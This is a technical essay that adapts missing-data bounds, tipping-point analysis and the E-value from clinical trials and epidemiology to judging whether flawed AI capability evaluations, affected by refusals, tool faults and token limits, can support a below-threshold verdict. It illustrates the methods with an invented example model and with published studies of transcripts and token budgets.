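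That research suggests that spurious failures are common. Kirgis and colleagues collect cases in which tool errors accounted for half or more of the failed tasks, and one in which a scoring bug led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. The AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports refusals and tool faults among the problems in 6,390 transcripts, which the institute collected from agents based on nine models working on 71 hacking tasks. One model submitted a refusal as its answer on roughly 30% of its tasks.

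Identifying these failures reliably is harder. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) wrote instructions for language models to scan transcripts for four kinds of flaw, then compared the results with human grades. The scanners did worst on tool failures. GPT-5.4 caught an estimated 74% of the cases that humans confirmed and Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 17%, with wide margins of error on both. Failed commands are common in any long run, and whether one spoils the result depends on what the designers intended. On CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific papers, the scanners flagged missing Python packages, although installing them is part of the task.

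Human graders can miss flaws too, and Mohl and colleagues warn that theirs may have. When planning their sample sizes, they assumed that humans would catch 80% of flaws and scanners 50%. If those rates applied to the invented test, and reviewers found 8 unresolved failures, the true number would be about 10 with human readers and about 16 with scanners, a difference large enough to decide whether the verdict is safe.

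### Worst-case bounds

Worst-case bounds assume nothing about the missing outcomes. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, derives them from an identity that holds for any population:

P(success) = P(success | observed) × P(observed) + P(success | missing) × P(missing)

The vertical bar means "among", so P(success | observed) is the success rate among the cases with an observed outcome. The data provide every term except P(success | missing), which could be anything from 0 to 1. Setting it to 0 gives the lowest possible success rate, and setting it to 1 gives the highest:

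lowest = P(success | observed) × P(observed)

highest = P(success | observed) × P(observed) + P(missing)

The distance between the two bounds equals the share of missing outcomes, and collecting more data of the same kind does not reduce it.

The testers never ran the invented model under the target elicitation, so all 100 outcomes are missing. Without an added assumption, the bounds on its success rate are therefore 0% and 100%.

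As with the elicitation gap, it is reasonable to assume that better elicitation never turns a success into a failure. The 12 successes then count as observed, and the range becomes 12% to 100%. If we also assume that only the unresolved failures could change, the 50 resolved failures count as observed too, which leaves 38 missing outcomes. The range then runs from p to p + u, where p is the observed success rate and u is the share of all tasks that are unresolved failures. Here that is 12% to 50%.

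The 30% threshold lies inside that range, so the test does not establish whether the model is below it. If only the eight refusals and tool faults were unresolved, the range would be 12% to 20%. The upper confidence limit for 20 successes in 100 is 27.3% by the Wilson method, so the finding that the model is below the threshold would hold even if all eight runs had succeeded.

The second assumption is much more fragile than the first. With eight failures unresolved, the testers are assuming that none of the 80 resolved ones would succeed under the target elicitation. If all eight unresolved runs succeeded, only three mistakes among the 80 would overturn the verdict. Testers who plan to rely on the narrow range should therefore be strict about what they call resolved, particularly if the target elicitation includes fine-tuning, which might fix failures that no prompt could.

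The bounds also show what researchers assume when they leave faulty tasks out of a benchmark score. Kirgis and colleagues examined 50 customer-service tasks from a benchmark called τ-Bench Airline and found errors in 25 of them, such as answer keys that contradicted the airline's policy. When they left those tasks out, the average share of tasks that 13 models solved in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Leaving the tasks out is sensible, but applying the 40% to all 50 tasks means assuming that the models would have done equally well on corrected versions of the faulty ones. Without that assumption, the average could be anywhere from 20% to 70%.

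### How many failures would have to become successes

Testers can also calculate how many unresolved failures would have to become successes to overturn the verdict. The model has 12 successes, and if 10 reversals brought it to 22 in 100, the upper confidence limit would be 29.5% and the testers could still report "below". An 11th reversal would raise the limit to 30.6%, above the 30% threshold, and overturn the verdict. It would take 18 reversals to raise the best estimate itself to 30%.

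For the Wilson limit there is a shortcut. The largest number of successes that still allows a verdict of "below" is the whole number just under:

nT − z√(nT(1 − T))

As before, n is the number of tasks, T is the threshold and z is 1.645. In the invented example, this is 30 − 7.5 = 22.5, so the maximum is 22.

The 11 reversals are close to the tipping gap of 11.6 percentage points from the previous section. They differ slightly because that calculation raised the confidence limit by a fixed amount, while here the limit is recalculated for each count, and the margin of error grows from 6.4 points at 12 successes to 7.6 points at 23.

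The number of unresolved failures determines how much investigation a verdict needs. In this test, the verdict would hold even if 10 of them became successes. Testers who find eight can therefore report "below" without looking further, but those who find 38 have to investigate.

Smaller tests take fewer reversals to overturn the verdict. With 3 successes in 25 tasks, also 12%, one reversal would be enough. With 120 in 1,000, it would take 157. Correlated tasks reduce the number as well. With the families of ten tasks and the correlation of 0.1 from the previous section, 8 reversals would be enough instead of 11, so the verdict on the test with eight unresolved failures would be overturned if all eight were reversed.

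Drug companies have used the same kind of count. Norris and Carron, in *Tipping Point Analyses*, describe one that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed. The trial compared a new product in 125 patients with a placebo in 60. During the first year, 14 patients on the product and 15 on placebo died of unrelated causes before they could have the event the trial was counting. The analysts changed these patients' records one pair at a time, as if each patient had gone on to have the event. The product's advantage remained statistically significant throughout, so the trial had no tipping point. Norris and Carron also changed the records in other orders and combinations, with the same result.

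### Raising the odds until the verdict flips

A count of reversals doesn't use any evidence from the resolved runs about how the unresolved ones would have turned out. Trial statisticians usually start by using such evidence, assuming that outcomes are *missing at random*. In the simplest case, this means that patients who dropped out would have done as well, on average, as those who stayed.

For the invented model, this assumption means the unresolved runs would succeed as often as the resolved ones. Of the 62 resolved runs, 12 succeeded, a rate of 19.4%. About 7 of the 38 unresolved runs would then succeed, and the overall success rate would also be 19.4% instead of 12%.

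The US National Research Council's *The Prevention and Treatment of Missing Data in Clinical Trials* (2010) stresses that nobody can test this assumption with the trial's own data, because the data contain nothing about the missing outcomes. In an AI test, 19% is too high if runs hit the token limit because their tasks are harder, and too low if the model was making steady progress when the limit stopped it. Measuring how often longer runs succeed can help show which is the case.

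Testers can make the assumption more believable by applying it within groups of similar tasks. Suppose 38 of the 100 tasks are easy and 62 are hard. On the easy tasks, the model solved 10 of 30 resolved runs, and 8 runs were unresolved. On the hard tasks, it solved 2 of 32 resolved runs, and 30 were unresolved. Filling in the missing outcomes at each group's success rate adds about 4.5 successes instead of 7.4, which gives an overall success rate of 16.5%.

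*Delta adjustment* is a form of tipping-point analysis that starts from an assumption like this. CAMIS's *R Tipping Point (Delta Adjustment)*, a tutorial from a project that compares statistical software, works through it with data from a real antidepressant trial. In that trial, 20 of the 84 patients on the drug and 23 of the 88 on placebo stopped treatment early, and their later depression scores are missing. The analysis goes as follows:

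1. Fill in the missing scores on the assumption that they are missing at random. The drug then lowers depression by 2.79 points more than placebo, with a p-value of 0.013.
2. Make every filled-in score in the drug group worse by a fixed amount, called delta.
3. Repeat the analysis. With a delta of 2 points, the benefit shrinks to 2.31 points and the p-value rises to 0.042.
4. Keep increasing delta until the conclusion changes. At 3 points, the p-value is 0.071. The result stops being statistically significant at a delta of about 2.27.
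5. Decide whether a delta that large is plausible. CAMIS advises analysts to agree on the acceptable range before they start.

A pass-or-fail outcome has no score to shift, so the National Research Council suggests using odds. Delta is then the logarithm of an odds ratio. The invented model's resolved runs had 12 successes and 50 failures, so their odds of success are 0.24. If 11 of the 38 unresolved runs would succeed, their odds are 11/27, or 0.41, and the odds ratio is 1.70.

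| Unresolved runs that would succeed | Odds ratio against resolved runs | Overall success rate | Upper limit | "Below" verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 38 | 0 | 12% | 18.4% | Holds |
| About 7 of 38 (missing at random) | 1.00 | 19.4% | 26.6% | Holds |
| 10 of 38 | 1.49 | 22% | 29.5% | Holds |
| 11 of 38 | 1.70 | 23% | 30.6% | Fails |
| 18 of 38 | 3.75 | 30% | 38.0% | Fails |
| 38 of 38 | Infinite | 50% | 58.1% | Fails |

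The verdict therefore holds if the unresolved runs have the same odds of success as the resolved ones, but not if their odds are 1.70 times as high. The best estimate reaches the threshold when their odds are 3.75 times as high.

These figures are calculated as if the testers had observed the filled-in outcomes, which makes the verdict look more certain than it is. Even if every unresolved run had exactly a 19% chance of success, there would be about a 10% chance that 11 or more of the 38 succeeded. The 19% is also only an estimate from 62 runs. Trial statisticians account for both sources of uncertainty with multiple imputation, which involves filling in the missing values many times with random variation and pooling the results.

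A rough version for the invented test calculates the upper limit from the 62 resolved runs alone. The limit is then 28.8%, so the verdict only just holds when outcomes are missing at random, and an odds ratio of about 1.16 would overturn it. The count of 11 is still correct for these particular 38 runs, but testers who argue from an assumed success rate without rerunning anything should use the stricter figure.

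### Judging a tipping point in a real trial

According to the National Research Council, a trial's result is equivocal if plausible values of delta would overturn it. If only extreme values would overturn it, it is reasonable to keep the original conclusion. The Council also recommends making this kind of sensitivity analysis a mandatory part of reporting a trial's main findings.

The cancer trial CodeBreaK 200 shows how people can agree on the method and still disagree about the result. It compared a new drug, sotorasib, with standard chemotherapy for advanced lung cancer. The rate of cancer progression or death was 34% lower on sotorasib. However, 13% of the chemotherapy group never received their assigned treatment, compared with 1.2% of the sotorasib group, and most of these patients withdrew within five weeks. If they were healthier than average, losing them would have made chemotherapy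 look worse than it was.

The FDA calculated that the positive result would disappear if the early dropouts from the chemotherapy group had a 55% lower risk than the analysis assumed, and concluded that the result was not robust. The drug's maker objected that the FDA's assumptions were too favorable to chemotherapy, and presented a different tipping-point analysis in which the result looked stronger.

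Oodally, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tipping Point Sensitivity Analysis for Missing Data in Time-to-Event Endpoints*, reconstructed the data from published graphs and tried several methods. The result tipped when they lowered the dropouts' risk by 49%. It also tipped when they instead assumed that 19% of the dropouts had stayed free of progression until the end of the study. The two percentages measure different things, and Oodally and colleagues warn against comparing them.

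To judge the 49%, the paper compares the dropouts with patients on the new drug, sotorasib. To overturn the result, the dropouts would have needed a risk about 23% lower than those patients had. That seems unlikely, since the dropouts had few other treatments available. Yet the assumptions this required moved the chemotherapy group's survival curve only modestly, which the paper takes as a possible sign that the FDA was right to be concerned.

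Evaluators could make a similar translation. An odds ratio of 1.70 means little to most readers. They can more easily consider whether 11 of 38 unfinished or broken runs would have succeeded, especially if the testers know how often similar runs succeeded when extended.

### Between the two extremes

Assuming that outcomes are missing at random rules out any systematic difference between resolved and unresolved runs, while the worst case allows any difference. Kline and Santos (2013), in *Sensitivity to missing data assumptions*, connect the two with a number, k, that runs from 0 (missing at random) to 1 (the worst case). They developed it for wage surveys in which many people do not report their earnings. k can be read as the share of missing cases about which the analyst assumes nothing, while assuming that the rest resemble the observed cases.

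For a pass-or-fail test, let q be the success rate among resolved runs and u the unresolved share of all tasks. The highest possible success rate is then:

q × (1 − ku) + ku

At k = 0, this is q, the missing-at-random estimate, and at k = 1 it is the worst-case upper bound. In the invented example, q is 19.4% and u is 38%, so the result ranges from 19.4% to 50%. It reaches 23%, where the verdict fails, at a k of about 0.12, and 30% at a k of about 0.35.

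The verdict therefore holds only if at least 88% of the unresolved runs resemble the resolved ones. Eleven reversals, an odds ratio of 1.70 and a k of 0.12 are all ways of expressing this same tipping point, so a reader comparing two reports needs to check that they use the same measure.

Kline and Santos compare reporting the critical k to reporting a p-value, since both let readers apply their own standard. They applied their method to US census data in which about a quarter of earnings were missing. The finding that education raised earnings more in 1990 than in 1980 was fairly robust, except among the lowest earners, but findings about changes between 1990 and 2000 were very sensitive to what the people with missing earnings data made.

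They also measured how much missing earnings differed from observed earnings. For a sample of workers from 1973, tax records supplied the earnings missing from the survey. Very high and very low earners were the most likely to lack valid answers, so earnings were not missing at random. AI evaluators can similarly fill in missing outcomes by rerunning the unresolved tasks.

### Are worst-case bounds too wide to use?

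A range of 12% to 50% seems too wide to be informative. Kline and Santos say that worst-case bounds are too conservative for most applied problems because they allow for patterns of missing data that most researchers would consider implausible. All 38 unresolved runs of the invented model seem unlikely to have succeeded when only 19% of the resolved ones did.

Manski's answer is what he calls the law of decreasing credibility: the more an analyst assumes, the less believable the conclusion becomes. The invented test shows the exchange:

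| Assumption | Possible success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% |
| Better elicitation never loses a success | 12% to 100% |
| In addition, only the 38 unresolved failures can change | 12% to 50% |
| In addition, half of the unresolved runs resemble the resolved ones (k = 0.5) | 16% to 35% |
| In addition, all of them do (missing at random) | 19.4% |

Every row uses the same data. A developer who publishes only the last row has a precise estimate, but anyone who doubts the assumption behind it can dismiss it. People who disagree about elicitation can still agree on the wider ranges, and if the verdict holds in the worst case, they have little left to dispute. If it doesn't hold, the table shows which assumption they need to discuss.

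The law applies to a fixed set of data. Manski (2025) notes in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* that richer data can ease the dilemma but not remove it entirely. Evaluators are better placed than most researchers to collect richer data, since they can restart a failed run the same afternoon, while trial statisticians usually can't bring back a patient who left a trial years ago.

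In a test of 100 tasks, each unresolved failure that the testers settle narrows the range of possible scores by one percentage point. They can stop before settling all 38 runs if 28 still fail under the target elicitation, because at most 10 can then succeed and the finding that the model is below the threshold holds. They can also stop once 11 succeed, since that overturns the finding.

Testers can save more work by rerunning only a random sample. Suppose they pick 8 of the 38 runs at random and all 8 fail again. If 11 or more of the 38 would have succeeded, this would happen less than 5% of the time. That risk adds to the 5% error rate in the original confidence limit, so testers who want to keep the total at 5% need to lower both error rates.

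The reruns have to use the target elicitation, because another failure with too few tokens would leave the outcome just as uncertain. If a run stopped because it ran out of tokens, it is better to continue it from that point than to restart it. A restart gives the model a second chance that it did not get on the other tasks, so it may succeed through luck and not because of the larger budget. Restarting is reasonable if the run ended because of a broken tool, since the model never had a fair attempt.

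Where reruns are too expensive, the transcripts still contain some information about the missing outcomes. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, studied customers who did not leave a rating after talking to a service agent. They had language models estimate each customer's satisfaction from the conversation. In partly simulated experiments with real conversations, this made the range of possible average ratings about 89% narrower than the worst-case bounds.

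The method can tolerate inaccurate estimates from the language model, but among customers with the same true satisfaction, the estimates must not depend on whether the customer left a rating. This condition would be hard to meet for runs that hit a token limit. A transcript that stops halfway looks less successful than a finished one, even if the model being tested was about to solve the task, so a language model would probably underestimate how many of these runs would have succeeded. Using the transcripts to choose which runs to extend first would be safer.

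## Adapting the E-value to elicitation faults

Counting reversals shows how many failures would have to become successes, but not what kind of fault could hide that many. A fault might ruin a few tasks completely or make many tasks slightly harder. The E-value deals with a similar trade-off by describing a confounder by two strengths: how much more common it is in one group than in another, and how much it affects the outcome. The formula does not work for a threshold test, but evaluators can similarly describe an elicitation fault by how many tasks it affects and how much harder it makes them.

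### How the E-value works

*Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research* (VanderWeele and Ding, 2017) illustrates the E-value with a study of infant deaths from respiratory infections. Infants who drank only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die as infants who drank only breast milk, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.8 to 8.7. The researchers had adjusted for birth weight, family income and several other factors, but not for smoking. If mothers who smoked were less likely to breastfeed, and smoke made infants more likely to die, smoking could explain part of the difference.

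Two risk ratios describe how strong such a confounder is. The ratio a is how many times as common the confounder is in one group as in the other. If 40% of formula-feeding mothers smoked and 20% of breastfeeding mothers did, a would be 2. The ratio b is how many times the confounder multiplies the risk of the outcome. Both ratios describe what remains after the researchers have adjusted for everything they measured. If the confounder has more than two levels, *Technical Considerations in the Use of the E-Value* (VanderWeele, Ding and Mathur, 2019) defines a as the largest ratio for any level and b as the largest ratio between any two levels.

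The most that a confounder of this strength can inflate a risk ratio is the *bounding factor*:

bounding factor = (a × b) ÷ (a + b − 1)

Suppose smoking quadruples an infant's risk, smoking is twice as common among formula-feeding mothers, and formula itself is harmless. The distortion is greatest if every formula-feeding mother smokes and half of the breastfeeding mothers do. If the infant of a non-smoker has a risk of 1, the average risk is 4 in the formula group and 2.5 in the breastfeeding group. Formula then appears to multiply the risk by 1.6, which equals the bounding factor, (2 × 4) ÷ (2 + 4 − 1). Dividing the reported 3.9 by 1.6 leaves a risk ratio of about 2.4, with an interval of 1.1 to 5.4, so confounding of this strength by smoking could not explain the whole association.

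Researchers seldom know a and b. VanderWeele and Ding therefore calculate how large the two would have to be, if they were equal, to explain the association completely. Setting both to E and the bounding factor to the observed risk ratio, RR, gives:

RR = E² ÷ (2E − 1)

E² − 2 × RR × E + RR = 0

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

The quadratic's second solution, with a minus sign before the root, is invalid because it is always below 1, and a and b must each be at least 1. For a risk ratio below 1, researchers first take the inverse.

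In the infant study, the E-value is 7.26. A confounder that was 7.26 times as common in the formula group and multiplied the risk of death by 7.26 could explain the association, but a confounder with both ratios below that could not. For the lower confidence limit of 1.8, the E-value is 3.0. VanderWeele and Ding consider this reasonably strong evidence that formula feeding itself raised the risk. (The E-value has nothing to do with the "e-values" that the statistician Peter Grünwald writes about, which allow researchers to keep adding data to a hypothesis test.)

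The same formula can show how strong confounding would have to be to move an estimate to a value other than "no effect". Researchers take the observed risk ratio and the value of interest, divide the larger by the smaller, and apply the formula to the result. One study found that infants whose mothers took antidepressants during pregnancy had 1.06 times the usual risk of heart defects, with an interval of 0.93 to 1.22. Suppose doctors would be concerned by a ratio of 1.20. Dividing 1.20 by 1.06 gives 1.13, which corresponds to an E-value of 1.5. A confounder associated with both antidepressant use and heart defects by a factor of 1.5 could have hidden an effect of that size.

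This version most closely resembles a below-threshold verdict, because the concern in both cases is that the true value is high even though the measured value is low. But VanderWeele and Ding warn that an E-value can't establish that an effect is absent.

### Why the formula does not transfer

In the invented example, the model solves 12% of the tasks and the threshold is 30%. The E-value calculated from the ratio of these figures (30/12 = 2.5) is 4.44, which has no meaning for elicitation.

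A confounder distorts a comparison because it is more common in one group than in the other. A threshold test has only one group of runs, and the 30% threshold is a level that someone chose. A broken tool therefore can't be 4.44 times as common in one group as in the other.

Treating the tested elicitation and the target elicitation as the two groups does not solve the problem. The model and the tasks are the same in both, so any difference in success rate comes from better elicitation. That difference is the elicitation gap the testers want to measure, whereas a confounder creates a difference that the exposure did not cause.

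The mistake could also be dangerous, because 4.44 looks reassuring. VanderWeele and Ding note that in medicine and social science, few variables affect both the exposure and the outcome even two- or threefold. Elicitation can have much larger effects. A better scaffold multiplied GPT-4 Turbo's success rate on the software flaws by 14.

### When the original formula applies

Some verdicts rest on a comparison between groups. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model helps people plan a dangerous experiment, and sets the threshold at a doubling of their success rate. Volunteers choose whether to use the model. Of those who use it, 24% succeed, compared with 20% of the others, which gives a risk ratio of 1.2.

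If skilled volunteers tended to work without the model, this comparison would understate how much the model helps. Moving the risk ratio from 1.2 to 2 requires a factor of 1.67, which gives an E-value of 2.72. To hide a doubling, skill would have to be 2.72 times as common among the people who did not use the model and multiply the chance of success by 2.72. If the upper confidence limit for the risk ratio were 1.6, the E-value for that limit would be only 1.81.

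The formula could also help when a developer argues that a new model is no more capable than an older one, but different teams tested the two on different tasks. Task difficulty might then confound the comparison.

Random assignment makes the calculation unnecessary. Furia and Torkar (2025), in *Mitigating Omitted Variable Bias in Empirical Software Engineering*, discuss studies of whether programming language affects code quality. Skilled programmers may prefer certain languages and also write better code. If researchers assign the languages at random, skill no longer influences which language a programmer uses. The developer in the invented example could likewise choose at random which volunteers use the model.

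### Two strengths for an elicitation fault

Evaluators can borrow the idea of two strengths from the E-value. The version below adapts it by analogy and is not an established method.

Let w be the share of tasks that a fault affects, and g the average amount by which fixing the fault would raise the success rate on those tasks. (In the earlier formulas, g was the gap across all tasks.) Fixing the fault would raise the overall success rate by w × g, so the verdict tips when:

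w × g = required gap

The required elicitation gap is 18 percentage points if the testers start from the invented model's observed success rate, and 11.6 if they start from its upper confidence limit. If a fault affects 30% of the tasks, fixing it would have to raise success on those tasks by 60 points in the first case, or 39 in the second, to overturn the finding.

| Share of tasks affected (w) | Gain needed on those tasks (g), 18-point gap | Gain needed on those tasks (g), 11.6-point gap |
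|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Impossible | Impossible |
| 0.15 | Impossible | 0.77 |
| 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

Plotting these pairs gives a curve. Faults below it leave the verdict standing, and faults on or above it overturn the verdict.

Some entries are impossible because no success rate can exceed 100%. The largest possible g is 1 minus the model's current success rate on the affected tasks. If the model solved 12% of them, g could be at most 0.88, so a fault affecting 20% of the tasks could account for at most 17.6 points of the 18-point gap. g can't be negative as long as better elicitation never turns a success into a failure.

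These limits mean that a fault can't overturn the verdict on its own if it affects a smaller share of tasks than the required gap. The eight refusals and tool faults in the invented test could add at most 8 points, less than the required 11.6. The 30 runs that hit the token limit (w = 0.30) could overturn the verdict, but about 12 of them would have to become successes, or 11 if the testers recalculate the confidence limit for each count as in the previous section.

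Testers have to decide what "affected" means before they look for evidence about g. The token limit applied to all 100 tasks, but only 30 runs reached it. If all the tasks count as affected, w is 1 and the necessary g is 0.116; if only the 30 count, w is 0.30 and the necessary g is 0.39. Either definition is correct, but w and g must use the same one. Suppose another team found that a larger budget raised a model's score by 12 points across all its tasks, which would be enough to overturn the verdict. If the testers applied that gain to only the 30 runs, they would calculate an overall gain of 3.6 points and wrongly conclude that the verdict was safe.

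The nearest equivalent of the E-value is the square root of the required gap, which is the value w and g must each have if they are equal. It is 0.42 for the 18-point gap and 0.34 for the 11.6-point gap. If neither w nor g is above 0.34, the fault is too weak to overturn the verdict.

### Calculating without judging

The E-value has had forceful critics since its introduction. Ioannidis, Tan and Blum (2019) argue in *Limitations and Misinterpretations of E-Values for Sensitivity Analyses of Observational Studies* that it may give researchers an excuse not to think seriously about confounding, because they can calculate it automatically.

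Blum, Tan and Ioannidis (2020), in *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies*, found 87 papers that reported 516 E-values. Only 19 of the papers compared the values with the strength of confounding expected in their field, and only 14 concluded that confounding probably threatened any of their main findings. The median E-value was 1.88 where researchers thought confounding had probably affected the result and 1.82 where they thought it had not, so the size of the E-value seems to have had little influence on their conclusions.

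Some researchers use a fixed cut-off. *State Trends of Cannabis Liberalization as a Causal Driver* treats an E-value of 1.25 as the usual minimum for a potentially causal relationship, and a risk ratio of 1.05 is enough to reach it. VanderWeele and Ding had explicitly declined to propose a cut-off because they thought the p-value cut-off had already done enough harm.

In *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, VanderWeele and Mathur (2020) accept that researchers misuse the E-value, but point out that omitting it is often worse. Of the 69 similar papers without E-values that Blum and colleagues also examined, 52 did not discuss unmeasured confounding at all. VanderWeele and Mathur recommend that researchers report the E-value for the confidence limit as well as the estimate, name the confounders they are worried about, and compare the E-value with measured associations.

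That comparison can be difficult. *Causality or confounding?* considers whether a tendency to overeat could explain the link between ultra-processed food and weight gain. The tendency's association with weight gain was strong enough, but there was too little data to estimate its association with eating ultra-processed food. The method requires both estimates, so the researchers could not apply it with confidence.

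This criticism applies fully to the adapted version. Anyone can calculate 0.34 without reading any transcripts. The number becomes useful only when testers name a fault, count the tasks it affected and estimate how much fixing it would help. They may well end up like the food researchers, with a good count of the affected tasks but no measurement of the gain from fixing the fault.

A universal cut-off would not make sense for elicitation, just as it does not in epidemiology. VanderWeele and colleagues explain that a risk ratio of 2 is unusual for death from any cause but not for suicide, which has known risk factors with ratios of 5 or even 10. Similarly, a 39-point gain might be very surprising if it came from rewording a prompt but unremarkable if it came from repairing a tool that the tasks depend on.

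### What a single number hides

Critics also object that the E-value is only a transformation of the risk ratio and adds no information about confounders. VanderWeele and colleagues agree that it adds no information, but argue that the new scale makes robustness easier to judge. They compare two hypothetical studies that both find a risk ratio of 1.18, with intervals of 1.04 to 1.33 and 1.12 to 1.24. Most readers would consider the evidence similar, but the E-values for the lower limits are 1.24 and 1.49, and confounders with a strength of 1.49 are noticeably rarer.

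The E-value of 7.26 for the infant study sets the two strengths equal, so it also leaves out the trade-off between them. A confounder that multiplied the risk of death by 5 would have to be about 14 times as common in the formula group to explain the association. If it multiplied the risk by 4, it would have to be 117 times as common. VanderWeele and Ding published the full curve of these combinations for this study, and the software package that Mathur, Smith and colleagues describe in *Sensitivity Analyses for Unmeasured Confounding and Other Biases in Observational Studies* can draw the curve for any risk ratio.

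Both objections are stronger against the adapted version. The equal-strength figure of 0.34 is the square root of 0.116, and it is hard to defend as a more intuitive scale because 11.6 points is easier to understand. The two strengths in the original E-value are both risk ratios, but here one is a share of tasks and the other is a change in success rate, and there is no reason to expect them to be equal. It is more useful to publish the curve, or the gain needed at the value of w that the testers found in their transcripts.

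### Bounds that real confounders do not reach

The bounding factor describes the worst case, and most confounders distort the result less. With smoking rates of 40% and 20% and a fourfold effect on risk, the distortion would be a factor of 1.38 instead of 1.6. If only 2% and 1% of the mothers smoked, it would be 1.03, although both risk ratios would be unchanged. VanderWeele and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that researchers should perhaps avoid the E-value when they know the confounder is rare.

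Sjölander (2020), in *A note on a sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding*, found that sometimes no confounder can reach the bound. Suppose 90% of people are exposed, and the outcome occurs in 99% of exposed people and 90% of unexposed people. If a and b are both 10, the bounding factor allows a true risk ratio as low as 0.21, but the worst-case lower bound is 0.9.

This flaw does not affect the E-value for "no effect". Sjölander proved that whenever the bound includes a risk ratio of 1, a ratio of 1 really is possible, so the E-value is "never unnecessarily pessimistic" in this sense.

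The adapted version largely avoids the problem. The product w × g is a fault's exact contribution, not an upper bound, and w already accounts for how rare the fault is. Testers only have to exclude values of g that would push a success rate above 100%.

A related criticism does apply here. Sjölander and Greenland (2022), in *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?*, quote Greenland's earlier warning that a low E-value can make a study look weaker than it is. Adjusting for strong confounders such as age and sex often removes much of the effect of unmeasured ones. Similarly, testers who have already fixed some faults may gain less from fixing the rest. If another team gained 20 points by giving a bare model access to a command line, that figure is a poor guide to g in a test where the model already had that access.

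### Many small faults

Ioannidis and colleagues worried that a large E-value may offer little assurance if there are dozens of unknown confounders, because their combined effect could be strong even if each has a modest effect.

Sjölander and Greenland argue that both worries are justified, using records of 288,253 Swedish cancer patients. They studied whether patients who had taken certain common painkillers were more likely to receive a psychiatric diagnosis later, and assumed that 14 recorded characteristics, such as age and cancer type, were the only confounders. Before adjustment, the risk ratio was 1.24, which has an E-value of 1.79. Adjusting for all 14 characteristics lowered the ratio to 1.15, so the confounding bias was only about 7%. Yet the two strengths of the combined confounders were 9.93 and 261, because each is the most extreme ratio that any combination of the characteristics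 can produce. A reader who knew those strengths would have wrongly concluded that confounding could easily explain the whole association, but it would also have been wrong to assume that strengths above 1.79 were implausible.

VanderWeele and colleagues reply that researchers can usually divide a complicated confounder into a few broad levels without losing much accuracy. In their example, using five levels reduced the confounder's two strengths from infinity and 55.6 to 2.17 and 1.55, and the remaining bias was under 1%. They also reply that if several strong confounders are known to be missing from a study, researchers should look for better data instead of calculating E-values.

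The adapted version uses averages over the affected tasks instead of the most extreme cases, so it does not produce misleadingly huge strengths. But the concern about many small causes still applies. Suppose five faults each affect a different 10% of the tasks, and fixing each one would raise success on its tasks by 25 points. None of them could overturn the verdict alone, even if fixing it made every affected task succeed. Fixing all five would raise overall success by 12.5 points, which exceeds the required 11.6. Testers therefore need to multiply each known fault's share of the tasks by its gain on those tasks, then add up the products before comparing the total with the curve.

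Adding up the effects of several faults works only if each fault affects different tasks. If a broken tool and a tight token limit affect the same 15 tasks, fixing either fault alone might gain nothing, while fixing both could raise the score by as much as 15 points. Testers who fix only one fault at a time could miss this gain, so they should also rerun the affected tasks with all the fixes in place.

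Unknown faults are harder to handle. Sjölander and Greenland quote MacLehose and colleagues, who call E-values for unsuspected confounders "an exercise in unwarranted paranoia" because epidemiology has no history of plausible associations collapsing when someone discovers such a confounder. In AI evaluation, however, the improved scaffold for GPT-4 Turbo did overturn an earlier impression of what the model could do. A list of known faults whose products add up to less than 11.6 points therefore gives only a minimum for the real gap.

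## Comparing the required gap with gaps that have been measured

Better elicitation would overturn the hypothetical verdict if it raised the model's score by 11.6 percentage points. To judge how likely that is, testers can compare this figure with the gains that other teams got from better elicitation.

The comparison is fair only if the measured gains come from similar tasks and models and start from a similar level of elicitation effort. For instance, a larger computing budget helps far more with hacking than with medical advice. The gains must also be in the same units as the required gap, and published summaries do not always make the units clear.

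### Larger token budgets

The most detailed measurements concern token limits. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks, with limits of 5 to 30 million tokens per run. Each model attempted each task ten times. When a run grew too long for the model to read at once, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary so the model could continue. The model could submit many answers, and in half the runs it received feedback on whether each was right.

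For every run, the researchers recorded how many tokens the model had used when it first gave a correct answer, so one long run also shows what the result would have been at any smaller token limit. The table compares the largest limit that published tests typically use with the limit in this study. The last column, calculated from the paper's figures, divides the gain by the number of times the limit doubled.

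| Benchmark | Budgets compared (tokens) | Average gain | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 points | 3.5 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic knowledge) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 points | 1.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 points | 2.8 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |
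| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 points | 0.03 points |

The first two gains are almost exactly the size of the 11.6-point tipping gap, so a verdict like the one in the invented example would be in doubt if it came from similar tests at the usual budgets. The averages are rough, though, because the spread was nearly as large as the average gain on both benchmarks and FrontierMath had only 12 tasks. The gain on TerminalBench looks negligible mainly because the budget rose by only a third. The gain per doubling of the budget was close to FrontierMath's, and all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens.

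AISI's July 2026 summary of its research gives figures that look much larger. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on software tasks, and raising it to 5 million improved performance by about 22% on academic tasks. These gains are probably relative, not percentage points. McFadyen and colleagues measured an average gain of only 11.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam over a wider range of budgets, so 22 points cannot be the average for part of that range. A relative gain of 25% would raise the invented model's score from 12% to 15% and its upper limit from 18.4% to 23%, and the verdict would hold. If the gains were percentage points, either one would overturn it.

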